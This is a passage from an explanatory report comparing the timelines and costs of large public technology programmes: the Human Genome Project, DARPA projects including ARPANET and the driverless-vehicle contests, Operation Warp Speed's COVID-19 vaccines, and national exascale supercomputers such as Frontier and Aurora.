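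The public consortium reported in *Nature* in February 2001 that coverage of the genome had risen from about 10 percent to more than 90 percent in roughly fifteen months. NHGRI reported that the public database GenBank held two billion of the genome's three billion letters by March 2000.

| Date | Share sequenced | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| April 1990 | 0.2% | Scattered stretches of the whole genome |
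| Early 1999 | about 10% | Whole genome |
| March 2000 | about 67% | Whole genome, mostly in rough form |
| June 2000 | 90% | Gene-containing part; 28% of this was finished |
| February 2001 | 94% | Whole genome, in the published draft |
| April 2003 | 99% | Gene-containing part, finished |
| 2022 | 100% | One genome without a Y chromosome |

By November 2002 a finished base cost less than nine cents and the centres could finish more than 1.4 billion bases a year, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). At that rate and price they could have sequenced the entire genome in just over two years for about $270 million. The cost per base had halved every two to three years since 1990, though the 1990 and 2002 figures may not cover exactly the same expenses. Sequencing costs fell much further after the project ended. NHGRI later estimated the cost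 of sequencing one person's genome at about $95 million in 2001 and a little over $1,000 in late 2015.

The draft of June 2000 came 150 months after Reagan's signature. Maps and technology took about 100 of those months, the pilots 35 and mass production 15. Much more money for sequencing in 1988 would mostly have paid for sequencing bases at a high price. Money for better machines could have shortened the first stage, but nobody can say by how much. The funding shortfall of the early 1990s may have lengthened that stage.

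### Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company that would sequence the human genome within three years. The company, Celera Genomics, planned to skip most of the mapping and use whole-genome shotgun sequencing. In this method, a laboratory breaks the entire genome into fragments, reads them and uses a computer to join them by matching their overlaps.

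Four months later the public project moved its own target completion date from 2005 to the end of 2003. In *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, Collins, Patrinos and colleagues (1998) also promised a "working draft", a rougher version with gaps, by the end of 2001. In March 1999 the project's leaders moved the draft's deadline forward to spring 2000. Celera is often said to have forced these changes.

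The dates and some of the funding changes fit that account. Within days of Venter's announcement, the Wellcome Trust raised its funding so that the Sanger Centre could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. NHGRI's spending on research centres almost doubled, from $71 million in fiscal 1998 to $139 million in 1999, while its grants for individual projects fell by $18 million.

But the public project had its own reasons to speed up. NHGRI (1998) described the new plan as the result of a year and a half of consultation, so the review began more than a year before Celera existed. The pilots were already due to end in 1999, with full-scale work to follow if they succeeded. BioCentury's *Genomic one-upsmanship* (1998) acknowledged the long review but still interpreted the timing as a response to the companies. When the target date was brought forward again in 1999, the project's leaders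 credited the efficiency of the pilots and some researchers credited competition, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule*. Perkin-Elmer also sold its new capillary machines to both sides, so the public centres would have become faster even without a rival.

Celera most clearly influenced the decision to publish a draft first, since the public centres had previously planned to finish each stretch before moving on. That decision probably gave researchers most of the genome a year or more sooner. The effect on the finished sequence was smaller, at most two and a half years, and falling costs explain part of that. Celera's own result does not show what a company could have done alone, because Celera combined its data with the public project's.

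### Data, finished sequence and medicine

The sequence became usable gradually. From 1996 the centres released new stretches quickly and without restrictions, and gene hunters had been using the genetic map since 1994. The best single date for first capability is June 2000, when the consortium announced the draft. The NIH Catalyst's *Running with the Genome* (2000) described NIH scientists already making discoveries with the draft a few months later.

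The finished reference came out on 14 April 2003. It had fewer than 400 gaps, down from about 150,000 in the draft, and less than one error per 10,000 bases. The unbroken stretch containing a typical base grew from 81,900 bases to 27 million. This saved a good deal of laboratory work for researchers searching a region for a rare mutation.

The 2003 sequence covered only a little over 90 percent of the genome, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. In the missing regions, sequences repeat many times, and a machine that reads a few hundred bases at a time cannot tell the copies apart. NHGRI predicted in 2003 that closing the gaps would need new technology and separate research projects. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium closed them in 2022 with machines that read many thousands of bases at a time, adding nearly 200 million bases. Its genome had no Y chromosome, which the consortium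 completed in 2023. Judged by the 1990 goal of the "complete sequence of human DNA", full capability arrived in 2022, but for most users it arrived in 2003 because the missing regions hold few known genes.

It is harder to say when the project produced medical benefits. When the project was seeking money, one supporter told a senator that it could find the cause of some 2,500 diseases "at one shot". NIH and DOE were more careful in their 1990 plan, which left medical applications out of the project's immediate objectives. NHGRI's count of known disease genes rose from fewer than 100 in 1990 to more than 1,400 in 2003, but finding a disease gene does not in itself provide a treatment.

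One well-documented treatment is vemurafenib, a drug for advanced melanoma. In June 2002 researchers at the Sanger Institute reported that most of the melanomas they tested had a mutation in a gene called *BRAF*. They had found it in the first stage of a systematic search of the genome for cancer genes, a search that the public sequence made practical. Companies then developed vemurafenib, which blocks the mutant protein. In a trial published in 2011, 84 percent of patients on the drug were alive after six months, against 64 percent on chemotherapy. American regulators approved it that August.

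| Start of the clock | Draft in use (June 2000) | Finished reference (April 2003) | Melanoma drug approved (August 2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor: first practical sequencing methods (1977) | about 23 years | about 26 years | about 34 years |
| DOE's announcement (1986) | about 14 years | about 17 years | about 25 years |
| First dedicated appropriation (December 1987) | 12.5 years | 15.3 years | 23.7 years |
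| Official start (October 1990) | 9.7 years | 12.5 years | 20.9 years |

Two years passed between the draft sequence and the discovery of the mutation that vemurafenib targets, and nine more before the drug was approved. The sequence shortened the search for a target but did little to speed up the chemistry and the trials. Cystic fibrosis treatment was also slow to follow the discovery of its gene, which researchers found in 1989, before the project officially began. The first drug to act on the faulty protein reached patients in 2012. Vemurafenib is a favourable case, because one mutation drives many melanomas and a drug can block its protein. Many common diseases involve hundreds of genes, each with a small effect, and treatments for those have taken longer.

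### Early and under budget?

In April 2003 NHGRI announced that the project had finished two and a half years early and had cost $2.7 billion, less than the estimated $3 billion (both in fiscal 1991 dollars).

The deadline comes from the 1988 estimate of about 15 years, which the agencies repeated to Congress's appropriations committees in February 1990, as Human Genome News' *Five-Year Plan Goes to Capitol Hill* (1990) recorded. The 15 years end in 2005 if counted from October 1990, but in December 2002 if counted from the first appropriation, which would make the project four months late. Counting from October 1990 is defensible, because the estimate assumed $200 million a year and the agencies had far less in the 1980s. The goal had also narrowed, from the complete sequence to 95 percent of the gene-containing part. The project comfortably exceeded this narrower goal and finished about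 eight months before the deadline in the 1998 plan.

The cost should be compared in constant dollars, because the planners expected the $200 million a year to rise with inflation. Their estimate covered 15 years, but the agencies paid for only 13. Thirteen years at $200 million would have been $2.6 billion, slightly less than the agencies spent, so the project cost less than estimated only because it ended sooner.

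Other countries also helped the project finish sooner. In 1990, NIH and DOE wrote that foreign contributions would shorten the project and should not reduce American funding. Britain's Sanger Centre later produced almost a third of the sequence. The $2.7 billion covers only spending by the two American agencies.

Other totals for the project use dollars from different years. The table above adds up to $3.6 billion without adjusting for inflation, and NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* gives $5.4 billion in 2012 dollars. Comparing either figure with the original $3 billion would wrongly suggest a large overrun. It is just as misleading to treat $3 billion as the cost of the first human genome and compare it with the roughly $300 million that Celera spent. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, sequencing human DNA took only a small fraction of the budget, which also paid for work on mice,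 flies, worms and yeast, for new technology and for research on ethics.

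## DARPA programmes and Operation Warp Speed

Apollo and the Human Genome Project each had one main goal and a budget that Congress had voted for it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the Pentagon, spreads its money over about 300 projects, most of which last a few years. Politicians often cite DARPA as proof that governments can move fast, and Congress has copied its design for energy and intelligence research. DARPA teams often have a working prototype within four years, but other organisations have to turn the results into something people can use, and routine use usually takes much longer. The COVID-19 vaccines of 2020, which drew on research that DARPA had helped fund, are only a partial exception.

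### How DARPA works

DARPA reports a budget of $4.3 billion for fiscal 2026. It has no laboratories of its own. About 250 government employees, nearly 100 of them programme managers, hire companies, universities and other laboratories to do the research.

DARPA's programme managers usually come from universities or industry and stay for three to five years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) explains. A manager devises a programme, chooses the researchers without having to consult a review panel, and can recommend stopping the work. The head of the manager's office and DARPA's director must agree. About a quarter of the managers leave each year. DARPA argues that a short stay makes people hurry, while critics say that newcomers repeat old work because nobody remembers it.

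DARPA generally funds an idea for three to five years, just long enough to find out whether it is feasible. Managers set milestones in advance and use them to decide whether to continue funding. In a typical arrangement, a manager might pay five teams to try out a new sensor, keep the best two after 18 months, and then pay one of them to build a prototype. This limits the money spent on weaker ideas.

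The agency funds "proof-of-concept" prototypes but not operational systems, according to DARPA (2024). A military service, another agency or a company has to develop the prototype further, a hand-over that DARPA calls transition. DARPA's budget covers basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, but not the next two stages in the Pentagon's system, when engineers refine a prototype and prepare it for production. A service that wants the technology must fund those stages itself, and it may not want the technology, as when the Air Force at first resisted investing in stealth aircraft.

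DARPA's money comes from a general appropriation for defence research, and Congress seldom votes on individual projects, so most have no appropriation date from which to measure a lag. The lags below therefore start, where possible, when DARPA committed money. They include no equivalent of the months or years it took to win a vote for Apollo and the genome project, so DARPA looks somewhat faster by comparison.

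### How often programmes transition

Nobody has a reliable transition rate for DARPA as a whole. For its 2015 report *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, GAO tried to calculate one for the 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014, but gave up because DARPA had defined and recorded transition inconsistently. That rate would also have excluded programmes that DARPA stopped early.

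GAO analysed documents from a random sample of ten programmes to find what had helped them transition. Two factors, military or commercial demand for the technology and DARPA's lasting interest in the field, were generally visible when a programme began. The other two, close work with the eventual user and the achievement of clearly defined technical goals, appeared later. The sample can suggest why programmes transition, but it is too small to show how often they do. If the true rate were 50 percent, a random sample of ten would contain three or fewer successes, or seven or more, about a third of the time.

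GAO also found that managers received little training in transition and that DARPA's reviews did not regularly assess their plans for it. The Pentagon declined to act on any of GAO's three recommendations, and GAO closed them as not implemented. DARPA argues that a 100 percent transition rate would mean it was taking too little risk. That is reasonable, but DARPA also counts a project as valuable even if it misses its goal, so very little could count as a failure. GAO complained about the agency's poor records on transition as early as 1974. Its audit *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) examined the Pentagon office that oversees DARPA but did not calculate how often DARPA's programmes transition.

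*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson, 2001), a study funded by DARPA, traced 18 programmes that the agency had started in about fiscal 1991. Because the study chose programmes by starting date, its sample included failures. Twelve of the 18 had transitioned, five had failed and one was still in development. The success rate was 67 percent, compared with the roughly 25 percent the researchers had expected.

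The mix of programmes and the way transitions were counted probably raised that figure. Five of the 18 were "insertion" programmes, meant to get a technology into military equipment quickly, and four were consortia in which companies shared the cost. Seven of those nine transitioned, compared with five of the other nine. A product also counted once a major development programme had adopted it, even if no soldier was using it yet. Because the sample is only 18 programmes, the result is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 44 to 84 percent.

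For comparison, GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) reports that 51 percent of completed prototypes at another Pentagon office had moved into production. That office adapts commercial technology, which should be easier than inventing something new, and the figure excludes unfinished prototypes.

According to Richardson and colleagues, it usually takes five to 20 years to get from the start of a DARPA programme to a fielded system. Some of the delay is administrative. Managers told them that inviting proposals, choosing one and negotiating the contract could take a year, a quarter of a four-year term at the agency. Other managers described programmes that ended before anyone was ready to take them over. DARPA stopped SPEAKeasy, a military radio project, two and a half years early, and its manager found someone to take it over only by chance.

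### ARPANET

In February 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran DARPA's computing office, obtained about $1 million to connect the computers at research centres the agency funded. The centres had incompatible machines and kept asking for more, and a network would let them share. Lawrence Roberts, an engineer Taylor recruited, wrote the detailed plan, which DARPA approved in June 1968. Bolt Beranek and Newman, a company in Massachusetts, started work at the beginning of 1969 on the small computers that would pass messages between sites.

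DARPA had been funding the ARPANET computer network for three years and eight months when the first login between two of its computers succeeded on 29 October 1969. A student at the University of California, Los Angeles, logged in to a computer at the Stanford Research Institute about an hour after the system had crashed two letters into the first attempt. The contractor had needed only ten of those months to build the equipment.

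Few people could do much with the network at first, because each site had to write software for its own machine. Most sites finished this work in 1971 and 1972. DARPA demonstrated the network publicly at a conference in Washington in October 1972. A year later, email accounted for about three quarters of the traffic, though it had hardly featured in the original plans. In July 1975 DARPA handed the network over to the Defense Communications Agency to run as a working service, nearly nine and a half years after Taylor got the funding.

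ARPANET also had a head start, because Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation in the early 1960s and Donald Davies in Britain in 1965 had independently worked out packet switching. In this method, computers split a message into blocks, send them separately and reassemble them on arrival. The internet took far longer than ARPANET. The network adopted the internet's present communication rules in January 1983, and most households that went online did so after the mid-1990s.

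### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1983, a year after Japan began a national project to build intelligent computers, DARPA published a plan for machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It proposed spending $600 million over the first five years, and Congress provided the first money that December. To show what the research was for, DARPA promised the Army a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, the Air Force an electronic co-pilot and the Navy a battle-planning aid.

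The planners scheduled advances in chips, computer vision and rule-based reasoning so that each would be ready when the three systems needed it. Research fell behind schedule, and a delay in one field held up work in the others. The vehicle depended on processors and vision software that did not yet exist, so its builder, Martin Marietta, used what was available. In May 1985, 17 months after the appropriation, the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at roughly three kilometres an hour.

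By 1987, DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle could drive at about 20 kilometres an hour on a road, but shadows and mud interfered with its vision system. Across open country, where the Army would have needed it, it covered about 600 metres at walking pace. DARPA ended work on it in 1988. The Pilot's Associate, an electronic co-pilot, never entered service, and the agency moved its money towards supercomputers. By 1993, DARPA had spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which included both projects.

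In 1988 the vehicle looked like a clear failure, although it had reached its first demonstration on time. That demonstration was a poor guide to later results because following a dry, empty road was the easy part of the problem. The money still supported progress in speech recognition and parallel computing, and it helped Carnegie Mellon University build a group that worked on self-driving vehicles for the next two decades.

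### From the Grand Challenges to robotaxis

In 2000 Congress set a goal of having a third of the military's ground combat vehicles operate without a crew by 2015. DARPA, which had recently gained the power to award prizes, responded by organising a race for driverless vehicles and briefed potential entrants in February 2003. It offered $1 million to the fastest team to finish a desert course of about 142 miles. On 13 March 2004 the best entry, from Carnegie Mellon, travelled a little over seven miles before getting stuck.

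DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in October 2005. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. Entrants improved this much in 19 months largely because they had already built vehicles and learned from the first race how those vehicles failed. In November 2007 DARPA held a third contest on the streets of a disused air base, where vehicles had to obey traffic rules among moving cars. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

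The contest vehicles were still far from a taxi service, because they had to succeed only once, on a closed course with no pedestrians. In January 2009 Google hired leading engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after the successful desert race and almost 37 years after the first appropriation for Strategic Computing. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

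Private investors paid for nearly all of the later work on self-driving cars. DARPA's three contests offered prizes worth a few million dollars, while Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single round in 2024. Several rivals spent billions and gave up, including Argo AI in 2022 and General Motors' Cruise robotaxi business in 2024. The military, the intended customer, missed its 2015 goal by a wide margin.

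DARPA still uses contests. Its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair software flaws, finished in August 2025 with a top prize of $4 million.

### RNA vaccines

Most older vaccines contain a weakened or killed microbe, or a piece of one, which manufacturers have to grow. An RNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that the patient's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus. A manufacturer can switch to a new disease by changing the instructions, which appealed to DARPA because it wanted to protect troops from infections that nobody had yet identified.

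DARPA began funding RNA vaccine research at the German company CureVac and its partners in 2011. In October 2013 it awarded up to $25 million to Moderna, a three-year-old company that had not yet tested a product in people. Moderna began a human trial of an RNA vaccine against a strain of bird flu in December 2015, a little over two years later, and had an authorised COVID-19 vaccine five years after that.

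DARPA fairly lists mRNA vaccines among the technologies it contributed to, but the science was older. In 1990 researchers injected RNA into mice and found that the muscle cells made the protein it encoded. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change that stopped RNA from setting off a damaging immune reaction. Others developed the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells, and government scientists worked out how to stabilise the spike protein of coronaviruses. Investors put far more money into Moderna than DARPA did. The agency contributed by backing the idea when big vaccine companies still doubted it, which may have brought Moderna's first vaccine trials forward by a year or two.

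### Operation Warp Speed

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna and NIH chose a vaccine design within days, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Congress had passed its first emergency appropriation for the pandemic only ten days earlier, too late to have sped up the design or the first batch.

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. It combined the health department's money and scientific staff with the Pentagon's experience in contracts and logistics. The goal was to have 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021.

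A company normally develops a vaccine one step at a time. It tests safety in a few dozen people, compares doses in hundreds, then runs a trial with tens of thousands, and it equips a factory only when success looks likely. Each step costs more than the last and most candidates fail, so waiting limits the company's losses. Warp Speed paid companies to overlap these steps. Manufacturers prepared factories and made doses while the trials were running, and the government would absorb much of the loss if a vaccine failed. The government also agreed to buy doses before regulators had authorised them, so a company whose vaccine succeeded was sure of a buyer.

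For Moderna's vaccine, 342 days passed between the publication of the sequence and American authorisation on 18 December.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Sequence published to first volunteer | 65 |
| First volunteer to start of the main trial | 133 |
| Start of the main trial to first result | 112 |
| First result to authorisation | 32 |

Extra funding allowed the steps to overlap but could not speed up the main trial much. Its 30,000 participants received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers had to wait until enough of them had caught COVID-19 to compare the groups. The first analysis came after 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. The trial would have taken longer if infections had not been rising fast in the United States that autumn. Regulators also wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose.

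Nobody knew which vaccine would work, so Warp Speed backed six, using three different techniques.

| Developer | Technique | Government commitment in 2020 | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | RNA | $1.95 billion | December 2020 |
| Moderna | RNA | about $2.5 billion | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Harmless virus as carrier | about $1.5 billion | February 2021 |
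| Novavax | Purified protein | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus as carrier | up to $1.2 billion | None |
| Sanofi and GSK | Purified protein | up to $2.1 billion | None |

Three of the six vaccines backed by Operation Warp Speed were available within a year of the first emergency law. The government committed about $3.3 billion to the two that American regulators never authorised, because it could not know in advance which would succeed. That sum was small next to the cost of a longer pandemic. Overlapping the steps of development and manufacturing also produced some waste. In 2021 workers at a contractor's factory in Baltimore ruined about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine by mixing up ingredients.

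Health workers in the United States began receiving the Pfizer vaccine on 14 December 2020. The appropriation lag was therefore just over nine months.

| Start of the clock | Time to the first public vaccinations |
|---|---|
| RNA injected into mice (1990) | about 30 years |
| Karikó and Weissman's modified RNA (2005) | about 15 years |
| DARPA's award to Moderna (October 2013) | 7.2 years |
| Virus sequence published (January 2020) | 11 months |
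| First emergency appropriation (March 2020) | 9 months |
| Operation Warp Speed announced (May 2020) | 7 months |

Operation Warp Speed officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about three million had received a dose by then. Manufacturers delivered the 300 millionth dose around the end of April 2021, nearly 14 months after the law and three months after the deadline.

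It is hard to say how much time Operation Warp Speed's funding saved. Pfizer turned down government funding for its trials and still finished first, although it had a $1.95 billion contract for doses it could deliver, and its partner BioNTech received help from Germany. Without Warp Speed, Pfizer's vaccine would probably have arrived at about the same time. Moderna was smaller and could not easily have paid for a 30,000-person trial and new production lines on its own. The funding probably did more to increase the number of doses available in early 2021 than to bring forward the first one.

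Warp Speed also had advantages that most programmes lack. The technology was nearly ready, every government wanted the product, and researchers could test it while the disease was spreading widely. Warp Speed also paid for the late stages that DARPA leaves to others, and the government was a committed buyer from the start, the kind of demand GAO had found to matter most.

### Is DARPA fast?

The four programmes reached a working demonstration in one to four years. Use came much later, when it came at all.

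| Programme | Start of the clock | Working demonstration | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET | February 1966 | First login, October 1969 (3.7 years) | Hand-over as a working service, July 1975 (9.4 years) |
| Strategic Computing vehicle | December 1983 | Road test, May 1985 (1.4 years) | None; cancelled |
| Grand Challenges | February 2003 | Desert race, October 2005 (2.6 years) | Public robotaxis, October 2020 (17.6 years) |
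| RNA vaccines (Moderna) | October 2013 | First human trial, December 2015 (2.2 years) | COVID-19 vaccine, December 2020 (7.2 years) |

The short times in the third column are partly a result of how DARPA works. It funds programmes for three to five years and stops those that aren't progressing, so few of its prototypes will have taken ten years. The demonstrations also differ in how close they were to practical use. ARPANET's first login used the same equipment that sites went on using, but a vehicle that had crossed a desert once still needed years of work before it could carry passengers.

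DARPA projects seem to take about as long as major weapon programmes to go from start to routine use. Richardson and colleagues gave a range of five to 20 years for DARPA, and GAO puts the average for major weapons at about 12. The two figures do not measure the same thing, however. A weapon programme often begins with technology that someone else has already demonstrated, so the time DARPA spends on a technology can add to the weapon programme's own. Stealth was one of the quicker cases. DARPA hired companies to design a stealth aircraft in 1975, a test plane flew in 1977, and the Air Force had its first operational squadron in 1983, helped by a large secret budget and strong support from senior officials.

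These examples are all well known, and three of the four in the table are successes, so they make DARPA look better than a fair sample would. The Congressional Research Service describes some less successful projects. During the Vietnam War, DARPA paid for a mechanical elephant to carry loads through the jungle, until its director called it a "damn fool" project and stopped it. In 2011 an experimental hypersonic aircraft was lost nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight, and in 2020 a contest to launch satellites at short notice ended without a winner.

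DARPA's records also leave out modest successes. Richardson and colleagues looked closely at the programmes begun in 1991 and found that their earlier list of the decade's transitions had included only half of the successful ones. A technology may change hands several times before it reaches the field, and by then the manager who started it has usually left. People therefore remember the internet and the mechanical elephant but forget modest successes such as ceramic bearings.

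For someone planning a similar programme, the 18 that began in about 1991, failures included, are a better guide than the famous four.

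## National supercomputers

Governments buy a new national supercomputer every few years, often for the same building and from the same few manufacturers. This makes the purchases closer to a repeated experiment than most public technology programmes are. According to Rogers, in *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?*, the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee installed new machines in 2009, 2012, 2017 and 2021, each seven to 12 times as fast as the last. Researchers use these machines to simulate weather, fusion plasmas and nuclear weapons, among other things.

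Oak Ridge's 2021 machine, Frontier, was the first to pass one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second, on a standard algebra test. The TOP500 list twice a year ranks the world's fastest computers by their results on that test.

### Six machines

The table gives the dates for Frontier and five machines of similar scale. A machine counts as working from its first headline result on the algebra test. For some months afterwards, only selected teams can run research on it while engineers look for faults. A national machine is meant for researchers across a country, so first capability here means the date it opened to general users.

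| Machine | Programme start | Contract | Planned delivery | Working machine | First capability (general user access) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, Japan | April 2014 | April 2019 | 2020, later 2021 | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Frontier, US | July 2016 | May 2019 | July 2021 | May 2022 | April 2023 |
| Aurora, US | April 2015 | March 2019 (second contract) | 2018, later 2021 | May 2024 | January 2025 |
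| El Capitan, US | July 2016 | August 2019 | 2023 | November 2024 | 2025, for classified work |
| JUPITER, Germany | 2018 | October 2023 | 2022–23, later 2024 | November 2025 | By November 2026 |
| Alice Recoque, France | 2018 | November 2025 | 2027 | Not yet | Not yet |

The programme dates are less exact than the others. DOE announced the first version of Aurora in April 2015 and formally approved the need for exascale computing in July 2016. The European date is the founding of EuroHPC, through which the European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together. JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, and Alice Recoque is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Fugaku led the TOP500 list for two years but never reached an exaflop on the standard test.

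| Machine | Years from contract to working machine | Years from contract to general users | Years from programme start to general users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 1.2 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Frontier | 3.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| JUPITER | 2.1 | at most 3.1 | at most 8.1 |
| El Capitan | 5.3 | about 6 | about 9 |
| Aurora | 5.2 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| Alice Recoque (plan) | 1 to 2 | – | about 9 |

The time from contract to users varies threefold among the finished machines, but only about one and a half times when measured from programme start. Countries sign the contract at different points in the work. Fujitsu had spent more than four years designing Fugaku and its processor before it signed the build contract, so the two years from contract to users in Japan cover little more than manufacture, installation and testing. DOE ordered Frontier and El Capitan before their chips were ready.

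The appropriation lag is harder to measure because the Department of Energy's laboratories buy computers from their annual budgets rather than through a single appropriation. The earliest exascale funding listed in the department's *FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022) is the $147 million its Office of Science received for fiscal 2016. Counted from December 2015, when President Obama signed that appropriation, the lag was 7.3 years for Frontier and 9.1 for Aurora, but the money paid for research and software, not the machines themselves.

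### From the call for bids to the first users

Rogers, who ran computing facilities at Oak Ridge, says Frontier took five years from the call for bids to full production.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Draft specification to call for bids (December 2017 to April 2018) | 4 |
| Call for bids to order (to November 2018) | 7 |
| Order to first cabinet (to September 2021) | 34 |
| First cabinet to first exaflop run (to May 2022) | 8 |
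| First exaflop run to full user operations (to April 2023) | 11 |

DOE did not announce the winning bidder until six months after the order, so the contract date in the first table slightly flatters Frontier.

Before calling for bids, a government has to agree to pay and choose a site. DOE takes each project through a series of formal approvals, starting with the need for it and ending with its completion. Frontier and El Capitan came from a joint call in April 2018. Nextgov's *DOE commits to more exascale* (2018) reported that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California planned to pay directly for its machine but kept the option of leasing part of it, depending on how Congress appropriated the money. The American laboratories already had computer halls and staff, while EuroHPC holds a competition to choose a host. It chose Jülich in Germany for JUPITER more than a year before it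 signed the contract.

Power and cooling upgrades take years, but a laboratory can start on them early. Oak Ridge's hall had 15 megawatts of capacity, and the draft specification allowed the new machine up to 40. Engineers used that limit to begin work in 2018, before anyone knew which computer would be installed. They ran two new power lines along a 2.2-mile route, partly through forest, and scheduled the work around a local bat's breeding season. At Livermore, a similar project finished on time in 2022 and under its $100 million budget, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The road to El Capitan*. El Capitan's computing hardware did not start arriving until March 2024, so the building did not cause that machine's delay.

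The long wait after an order is mostly for chips and other parts. Frontier's manufacturer, HPE, secured the processors through advance orders and emergency federal powers that gave it priority. But in May 2021, two months before the planned delivery, its managers still could not find 150 other parts because of pandemic shortages. Many were ordinary items such as bolts and voltage regulators. Ten people searched for parts full-time, and the last cabinet arrived in October, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*.

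Installation then took much longer than the deliveries. Frontier has about 60 million parts, and one failure could stop the whole system. By mid-May 2022 it had reached 614 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), barely half the promised speed. An analyst noticed that messages from higher-numbered processors took longer to handle, and the team traced this to a debugging option that was on by default in a software library. Turning it off raised the speed to 940 petaflops, and a day later Frontier passed an exaflop.

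Making Frontier reliable enough for everyone took another 11 months. In October 2022 the project's director, Justin Whitt, described failures in many kinds of part, according to insideHPC's *Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge* (2022). Whitt called them ordinary early-life faults, and the machine's opening to all users six months later supports him. Selected teams worked on Frontier before then, and one group's simulation of a laser-driven particle accelerator was a finalist for a major computing prize that year. A news report that dates Frontier to May 2022 therefore gives the date of a record, almost a year before most researchers could run their own programs on it.

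### Paying for the software first

Research programs written for one supercomputer often run badly on the next. The Frontier supercomputer gets most of its speed from graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, so a program has to divide its work into a huge number of parallel pieces. Programmers may also have to rewrite code for a different maker's chips. For example, they had to adapt a materials program written with Nvidia's software tools to use AMD's on Frontier. If this rewriting, called porting, starts only when the machine arrives, users spend the first years of an expensive computer's operation preparing to use it.

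DOE tried to avoid this with the Exascale Computing Project, a seven-year, $1.8 billion effort described as a response to economic and security needs (Exascale Computing Project, 2024). It cost about three times as much as Frontier and did not pay for any of the three American machines. The Office of Science's share was $1,326 million. About 43 percent went to research applications, 26 percent to shared software, 24 percent to research by chip and computer makers, and 7 percent to planning and management. The hardware research included $258 million over three years for six companies, according to Oak Ridge Today.

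Congress had appropriated 83 percent of the Office of Science's share by the end of September 2021, the month Frontier's first cabinet arrived. The work started slowly, costing $260 million over fiscal 2016 to 2018, a period in which the office received $516 million.

The project aimed for at least half of its selected applications to perform at least 50 times better than before. Teams practised on existing machines and then on small early versions of the new ones. Livermore installed three of these early versions for El Capitan, according to *CORAL-2 EAS-3 Deployment (Level-2 Milestone 7907)*.

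In May 2024 the director of the Exascale Computing Project reported that it had finished on time, under budget and well beyond expectations, and had trained more than 1,000 researchers in GPU computing (Diachin 2024, *DOE Exascale Computing Project*). "On time" refers to the schedule that DOE fixed in February 2020. In earlier budget requests, DOE had planned to finish a year sooner, and its estimate for the Office of Science's share rose by 15 percent between the fiscal 2018 and 2021 requests. That is a modest change for a research project of this size.

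Nobody can know how quickly scientists would have adapted to Frontier without the project. Some would have moved to GPUs anyway, since Oak Ridge had used them since 2012. The funding most plausibly saved time for large, complicated programs whose owners lacked the resources to rewrite them before they had a machine to run them on. The software that made Frontier useful in 2023 was developed in preparation for the machine, so counting that work moves the starting date earlier. A country that bought an identical computer without that software would probably wait longer for results.

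### Aurora

In April 2015 the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced Aurora, a 180-petaflop machine costing $200 million, for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Intel, the main contractor, was to deliver it at the end of 2018 with more than 50,000 of its planned Knights Hill processors, according to The Next Platform. The choice was partly a hedge, because two other machines bought under the same joint programme combined IBM processors with Nvidia GPUs. TOP500 describes Aurora as the architectural counterweight to them.

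Intel then dropped Knights Hill, so Argonne lost the only design it had on order. DOE renegotiated with Intel instead of starting again with another supplier, partly because it wanted chips made in the United States to help counter competition from China. Under the new deal, Intel and its subcontractor Cray would deliver an exaflop machine in 2021 for more than $500 million, Data Center Dynamics reported. Intel promised three kinds of chips from its own American factories, according to Deccan Herald.

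The new design depended on Ponte Vecchio, a GPU Intel had not finished, which in turn depended on an unfinished Intel manufacturing process. In May 2020 an Argonne Leadership Computing Facility fact sheet (2020) still gave 2021 as the delivery date. Two months later Intel said the process was in trouble and the chip would be at least a year late. DOE then confirmed that Frontier would be first, Data Center Dynamics reported.

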